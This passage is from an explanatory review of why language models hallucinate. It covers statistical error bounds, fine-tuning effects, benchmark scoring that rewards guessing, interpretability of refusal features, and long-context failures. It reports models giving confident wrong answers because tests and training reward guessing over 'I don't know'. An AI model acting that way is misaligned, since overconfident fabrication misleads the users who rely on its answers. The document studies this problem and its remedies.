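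Now suppose the classifier rejects some true statements, which make up a share q of the training text and therefore q/2 of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of q to all the statements that the classifier rejects. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for no more than |V|/|E| of the total. The false ones therefore have a total probability of at least q − |V|/|E|, which is again twice the misclassified share of the test, minus |V|/|E|. Miscalibration can lower this bound by at most δ.

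A small invented example illustrates the theorem. The training distribution contains the birthdays of 100 people, all equally common. The model has memorised 70 of them and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other 30 people. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. Each date for the 30 unknown people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects their true birthdays along with the false ones. These 30 misclassified statements make up 15% of the test. The 70 accepted statements have a total probability of 70% in both the model and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 15% − 100/36,400, or about 29.7%. The actual rate is 30% × 364/365, or about 29.9%.

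For a model that answers questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The rest of the inequality has the same form.

### Facts without a pattern

The theorem turns a question about hallucination into a question about when classifiers fail, which statisticians understand much better. Classifiers can fail because there is no pattern to learn. A model can apply spelling rules learned from some words to others, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

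Kalai and colleagues model each such fact as a random draw from the possible answers. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the trained model cannot depend on it. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats the date as if someone drew it after training. For these people, the classifier does no better on average than a coin toss, whatever the training method.

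The error rate then depends on how often the model has to supply a fact that was missing from its training text. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates this by counting the facts that appear exactly once. If a randomly chosen mention of a fact is the only one in the text, that fact would be new to anyone who had read only the rest. The share of such mentions therefore approximates the chance that the next mention will be of a new fact.

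Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the total number N of training examples. With at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a base model with δ = 0 gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues say at least 20% because they leave out these corrections in their example. They also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% on these numbers. It memorises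 every birthday in the text, including those that appear once, and guesses the rest. Its errors are therefore about people whose birthdays never appeared, and the 20 million single mentions only indicate how common such people are.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions are about 4 million better-known people, then five in six people in the text appear only once. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, the model will do worse.

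Capital cities appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once, is close to zero. The bound therefore predicts no errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate for other facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data the rate stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because new text also brings in new obscure items.

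### Causes other than missing facts

Invented references don't fit this explanation well. Authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and indexes copy the entries, so most references appear several times in training data. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that invented references were not statistically inevitable and that other designs or training methods might reduce them. The later improvement on Walters and Wilder's prompts is consistent with this, but doesn't show which change caused it.

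Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store references, since a database of titles built from the same text would be more reliable. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies how a system with little memory decides whether an item belongs to a set, and attributes hallucination to using that memory as efficiently as possible.

A model can also be too weak for its task. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same words with "He" in place of "She", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

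Modern models have a similar weakness in counting letters. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, but the correct number is one. The model receives words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

Kalai and colleagues list three further causes. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. Others are unlike anything in the training text. For example, a model trained on many copies of the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may get an unusual version wrong. A model can also repeat falsehoods from its training text, as with John Marsh and the lighthouse. Later training reduces some of these falsehoods, including common misconceptions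 and conspiracy theories.

The singleton bound does not explain why a model would misreport a document in its context. Kalai and Vempala point out that software could check statements about the document against its text and remove the unsupported ones. A weak model may still misreport text in its context, as with the miscounted Ds, where the word was in the question.

### Why abstaining escapes the bound

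The argument depends on δ being small after pre-training. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, requiring only that the statements the model rates above the threshold have nearly the same total probability in its output as in the training text. Even a useless model that gives every text the same probability meets this requirement.

Pre-training tends to make δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. Suppose the accepted statements make up 70% of the text, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of cross-entropy as this factor changes. If the model can make the adjustment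 and training has reached a minimum, the slope is zero, and so is δ.

Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on such questions is not the same as calibration in freely written text.

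Suppose the model with 100 birthdays answers "I don't know" for the 30 people it has no information on. It then avoids all errors by no longer matching its training text, in which "I don't know" never occurs. It gives that answer a probability of 30%, so δ is 30%. The classifier still rejects the 30 people's true birthdays, so 2 × err_iiv is also still 30%. The two cancel, and the bound falls to about zero.

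Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements. A calibrated base model would produce the phrase about as often as the text's writers did, and that depends on what they knew rather than on what the model has stored. The calibrated model in the supplement abstains at the same rate as the text and guesses the rest of the time.

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that has a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala (2025), in a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. Gemini 4 Carbon already comes close to zero on hard factual questions, though it answers fewer of them. Developers have less reason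 to train models to say "I don't know" when their tests reward guessing.

The strength of the calibration assumption also depends on how finely one groups the statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that if all statements are in one group, even a model that gives them all the same probability can be calibrated. Finer groups require the model's probabilities to be closer to the true ones everywhere. The 2025 theorem requires only two groups, above and below the threshold, so its assumption is fairly easy to satisfy.

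*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes between proving that a calibrated model must hallucinate and proving how often. In the 2023 analysis, one version of the bound has an error term that grows with the size of the training collection, so with enough text the bound guarantees nothing. An additional assumption about the probabilities of the facts removes this growth.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

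Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a stronger conclusion from computability theory, which studies what computer programs can and cannot do. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in some family and a list of all possible questions. One then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, this could give:

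| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so a model that is trained further still gets at least one wrong. Xu and colleagues then show that each model makes infinitely many errors, and finally extend the result to any language model that a computer can run.

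This proves that no program can give the right answer to every question that some program could answer. It doesn't show how often a real system will be wrong about birthdays or court cases, because the "correct" answers in the proof are chosen only to contradict the models. Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. A model that gets one question wrong at each length, measured in binary digits, makes infinitely many errors, but at a length of 20 digits it is wrong on only about one question in a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes from the infinite version of the theorem that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but rejects this pessimistic reading.

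The two sides also define hallucination differently. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Xu and colleagues' definition as any inconsistency between the model and the correct answers, which makes "I don't know" a hallucination too. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid answer, so they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

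*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid all hallucination by abstaining on every question. The harder problem is how many questions a system can guarantee to answer correctly without ever being wrong. Related theoretical work, including *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), studies a similar trade-off between how much of a language a system can produce and how often its output is invalid. In some of the cases constructed in this work, allowing more errors does not let the system produce more of the language.

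The case for retrieval is that it can supply missing facts. The inevitability result would still apply to a model that searches a fixed collection, because such a model is still a computer program. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless takes the result as a reason to give models outside help, such as retrieval.

### What experiments add

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination are related. They made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, which reduced hallucination. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support their account. The intervention is good evidence that calibration and accuracy can conflict, but it doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's error rate comes from facts missing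 from its training text.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors that missing facts cannot explain. One of their two tests has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that could fit either person, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model may pick Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity, even though the question excludes him. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, to see whether the model had them.

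Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, tested without web search, had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% when they were given only the candidates' names and had to recall the relevant facts. Many of the errors remained even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

The other test has 500 questions about everyday choices in which a familiar association points to the wrong action. In Hu and colleagues' example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The person should drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, but many models recommend walking because the distance is short. On the 500 questions, Gemini made 18 mistakes (3.6%), GPT 44 (8.8%), Claude 81 (16.2%) and DeepSeek 182 (36.4%).

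Counting facts that appear once would not predict these mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' more general theorem can treat them as the errors of a poor model, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. Hu and colleagues propose that a frequent association in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the question. Their mathematical version assumes that the question doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, so the model follows the more frequent association. That comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain, and an error rate as low as 2.5% suggests that the best models usually use the decisive fact. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a model has seen the two candidates together in training and learned how to choose between them. Their evidence also comes from the models' answers, not their internal computations. It shows that a model can have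 a fact and fail to use it, but it doesn't establish why.

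## How instruction tuning and scoring encourage guessing

After pre-training, a model makes up many of the facts that its training text lacked. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) asked two base models about things that don't exist. Llama-3-8B treated the invented thing as real 73% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 94% of the time. In a separate test, Llama declined to answer 29% of questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. Later training therefore has to teach a model when to abstain, but several common fine-tuning and testing methods work against this.

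### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning can't see which facts the model has stored. Suppose one example asks where Benedict is and gives the answer "Hubbard County". This trains the model to recall the fact if it has stored it, but otherwise trains it to give a specific answer without knowing the fact. Several researchers had conjectured that examples whose answers the model hasn't stored teach it to make things up in general.

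Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which facts the model already had, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

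The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, avoided most of the harm because the copies had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. After 50 passes, they had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. The decline was clearest in a copy trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

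Across all the training sets, a simple formula predicted accuracy on the test questions fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, as a fraction of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The harm also spread, more weakly, to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

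### Interference between similar names

A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. It repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy again fell on facts the models had reliably known, here by about 15 percentage points. It stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

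They then trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million places with realistic names cut accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on a million with random identifiers cut it by no more than 4. If practice in answering without knowledge had caused the loss, both kinds should have cut accuracy equally.

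The researchers also tested intermediate names for 10,000 invented places, replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. They measured how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
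|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the weights as one memory that all the names share. Training the model to answer "Greece" for Bergadena also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two names' representations. After enough of these updates, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan. Training on random identifiers affects Milan's scores less because their representations overlap less with Milan's.

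This suggests a remedy called self-distillation. The researchers trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained the model further with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The drop on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the drop shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7.

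The experiments are strong evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. A model could also become more willing to answer questions it never had an answer to, and this measure would miss that. The test with invented places covers only questions about which country a place is in, so it doesn't settle why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm spread to unrelated questions.

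### How later training weakens calibration

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, but it compared only the start and the end of the model's later training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares a smaller model, Mistral-7B, before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and then after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring model. The model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO and better calibrated at the two earlier stages.

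The paper attributes the difference to what each stage optimises. Suppose that for some kind of question, the right answer is A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper loss. A reward for right answers doesn't have this property. If the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. Training on that reward pushes the model to answer A every time, although A is right only 70% of the time. DPO trains on preferences instead of correctness, but it doesn't use a proper loss either.

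As a result, repeating a question becomes less informative, because a model that has learned to settle on its best guess may give the same wrong answer ten times in a row.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The scoring of most tests adds to the problem. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. They looked at ten tests from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

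Test scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which data and training methods developers choose and which version they release. A change that makes a model abstain more usually lowers its headline score, which gives developers a reason to drop the change. This argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it.

Some developers have evidently accepted a lower score. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

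| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older o4-mini above the newer model, although o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. When the newer model answers, it is right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The newer model does not seem to have less knowledge either. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues report that it became the more accurate of the two once the questions included an explanation of the scoring.

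### A penalty that the model can see

The remedy they propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and write it into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

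The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence p is greater than t, so the model should answer only then. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Ordinary scoring would give the same answer an expected 0.6 points. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

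Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should tell the model what the penalty is. Otherwise, a model that rarely guesses will score higher under some penalties and one that often guesses will score higher under others. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it guesses. They also propose adding penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

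To see how this would change the incentive, they ran a simple check for hallucination on four leading models of late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers in the table below are each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

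| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. It raised all four models' scores under a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, but lowered their accuracy.

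Adding the scoring rule to the question helped even without the check. At a penalty of one point, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 out of 100, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

A stated confidence threshold is harder to apply outside a test because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Sorting replies into three categories also leaves no place for a hedged answer, such as "probably the 1840s", which may be the most useful one. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when it fails to find an answer, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

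### Training models to abstain, and what it costs

Gekhman and colleagues also tried the most direct way of teaching abstention. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

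Across all questions, the change cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22% and right answers from 43% to about 36%, so the model was declining some questions it could have answered. The new labels also prevented the harm from long training. After 50 passes, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the abstaining model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it attempted, though it attempted slightly fewer.

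More recent work tries to avoid losing those answers by training models to report their confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.2 if it states 100%. This training improved the models' calibration without reducing their accuracy. The user, or the software around the model, can then decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

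Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names each and asked them to classify the species, or to reply "NA" if they didn't know one. The models classified the non-existent species in 33.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small Meta model. Abstaining on this test doesn't make a model less helpful, because an invented species has no correct classification. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the models with the lowest rates also decline questions about real species.

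GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the invented species. Yet on AA-Omniscience, which asks about real things, it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The two tests differ in many ways, but research on another model's internals may explain the gap.

### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. They looked for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped which ones strengthen or weaken others. They then checked parts of this map by turning features up or down in the model itself.

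They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model responds as an assistant. Unless suppressed, these features lead it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A second group of features responds to names the model recognises and suppresses the first group. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name leads to the default refusal being suppressed, and the model answers "basketball". If someone asks about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the refusal stays active and the model replies that it can't identify him.

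The researchers also made the mechanism fail on purpose. When they turned up the features for known names or turned down those for refusal, the model quite consistently answered that Michael Batkin plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

Natural misfires can happen because a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people had written. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model gave a plausible title even though it couldn't name a paper of his.

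Such a mechanism would make a model good at rejecting invented species and worse at questions about obscure details of real people and places. This fits GPT-5's two results, although the evidence for the mechanism comes from a different model and a handful of examples. The researchers also say that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Wrong answers with the right one within reach

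In the Karpathy example, the model may have stored one of his papers but failed to retrieve it. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the right answer was already in a model's probabilities as it began to reply. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 billion to 72 billion weights, on short trivia questions.

An answer often has several acceptable forms that begin with different tokens. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first token "Saint" had a probability of 24.4%, "C" 13.1% and "St" 11.5%. Including some rarer forms, the right answer had a total probability of 50.1%. But the most probable single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 31.2%. Because the model was set to choose the most probable token at each step, it gave the wrong answer even though the right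 one was more probable in total.

Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a right answer. If the total is at least 20% and the final answer is still wrong, they call it a commitment failure. Commitment failures made up 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

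That reading of the 16–47% range is too generous. In about 80% of the cases, the model began with a token that fits the right answer and then went wrong, as when it answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Many names begin with "Adam", so a high probability for that token is weak evidence that the model favored Smith. The study marked answers by matching text, so this group would also include right answers in a form missing from the answer list. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the first token alone can't show whether the model favored the right answer or a different phrase with the same beginning.

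In the stricter cases, the model's first token doesn't fit the right answer at all, as with "Mos". These cases made up between 2.9% and 10.2% of wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, 780 of 1,659 errors were commitment failures, but only 170 of those met the stricter definition.

Even in these cases, the model was less sure of the right answer than when it answered correctly. Using a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, Yeom and colleagues compare these failures with correct answers that also passed the 20% mark. The most probable form of the right answer averaged 26% in the failures and 78% in the successes. The wrong token averaged 44% in the failures, which leaves at most 56% for all forms of the right answer combined, well below the 78% for a single form in the successes. This contradicts Yeom and colleagues' description of the two groups as having the same total probability on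 the right answer, spread across several forms in the failures and concentrated in one in the successes.

In the strict cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with size among instruction-tuned models, from 31% to 57% in Qwen and from 33% to 49% in Llama, but stayed near 30% at every size among base models. This is consistent with the calibration results, where later training made models put more probability on one answer. That helps when the answer is right, but it also makes a wrong answer look more certain.

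It also limits one of the fixes that Yeom and colleagues suggest, which is to add up the probabilities of the different forms of each answer before choosing. This would correct the cathedral example. But in the large instruction-tuned models, the wrong token was on average about one and a half times as probable as all the forms of the right answer together, and in most such cases the model would still choose the wrong answer.

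These results suggest that a model can hallucinate even when it has stored the relevant fact. It can hold the fact so weakly that it ranks a wrong answer higher, or it can fail to recall the fact at all. Yeom and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Calderon and colleagues, which found that recall limits even leading models more than storage does. Kaplan and colleagues likewise suggest that some of the facts their models lost in fine-tuning may still be in the weights, even though direct questions no longer retrieve them.

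## How models lose information in long or cluttered contexts

A model can also get a fact wrong when the correct information is in its context. By early 2025 many models accepted contexts of 128,000 tokens, enough for a long book, and some accepted a million or more. But a model doesn't necessarily use all the text it accepts. How much it uses depends on the length of the text, what else the text contains, and how closely the question resembles the passage that answers it.

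### How a model picks out relevant words

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. As the model processes a text, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector of the current one. The model scores every token so far for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, write the result for token n as:

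C_n = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Here v_j is the information that token j carries and a_j is its weight. If the question is who designed the lighthouse, useful weights would be largest for "Agnes Holm" and "designed". A model performs this operation many times with different weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, each with its own set of weights.

A longer context can reduce the relevant token's share of attention because the attention weights must add up to 1. If that token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it has half the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens but only about 3% among 32,000. If it matches the question less closely and gets 100 times the ordinary weight, its share falls from 9% to 0.3%. This is only a rough picture, since real models have many attention heads and can learn to score tokens more sharply. It also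 suggests why clutter is a problem, because a passage that resembles the question without answering it takes weight away from the passage that contains the answer.

Position affects how a model uses information in its context. Attention scores depend partly on where tokens are, since the model has to keep track of word order. Each token can also draw only on the tokens before it, so when the question follows the documents, the model has to process them before it has any information about what the user wants.

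### Facts in the middle of many documents

In 2023, moving a passage could change whether a model used it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each. One passage contained the answer. The others came from a search for the most relevant passages without it. The researchers then changed only the position of the answer passage. With 20 passages, the models got these shares of the questions right:

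| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. When the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages, it did slightly worse than with no passages. The effect of the answer's position varied by model. Accuracy fell only slightly for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct when the answer was in the middle, and LongChat-13B's accuracy rose little when the answer was at the end.

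In a simpler test, the model received a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. With 300 pairs, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the target pair was at the worst position in the list, but it got every answer right when the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so reading before knowing the question can explain the failures on lists but not those on documents. Instruction tuning was not the main cause either, because MPT-30B had a larger gap between its best and worst positions before instruction tuning (nearly 10 points) than after it (about 4).

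*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that models lose information in long contexts because their training data doesn't teach them that important information can appear anywhere. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short segments within longer texts largely overcame the problem.

These results are now out of date, as are the early figures on invented references that Queen and Zou retested. Newer models have largely stopped missing facts in the middle of a long text, at least when they only have to look something up. A test published in early 2025 placed a fact at 26 evenly spaced points in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the question repeated the fact's key words, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 98.5% at the longest length, which is too high for there to have been a wide dip in the middle. The same test did find a dip when the question was worded differently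 from the fact.

### One irrelevant sentence

Irrelevant information can distract a model even in a short text. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a single irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model has to work out how much she spends in a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. The right answer is still $48, but with one prompting method, the model used the neighbour's ten months for Maria's soap and answered $960.

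The researchers tested 4,000 altered versions of 100 problems. When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered versions. It solved every version of only 6 problems, but this is a strict measure because each problem had about 40 versions and one wrong answer counted as a failure.

The added sentence lowered accuracy more when it resembled the problem more closely. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on a different one. It was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem and 76.6% when the name was unrelated. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

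Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the distraction made mistakes more likely but didn't remove the model's ability to solve the problems.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used the same approach with problems in which they could control the number and placement of distractions. The distractions affected both the steps the models chose and the arithmetic within those steps. Training on problems with strong distractions made models more robust, including on kinds of problems unlike those in training.

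Related text can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small Llama model continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt followed a sentence about Russia's main language, the model's top continuations included "Spanish". The added sentence made clear what kind of answer to give, though it didn't contain the answer itself.

### When the question and the answer share no words

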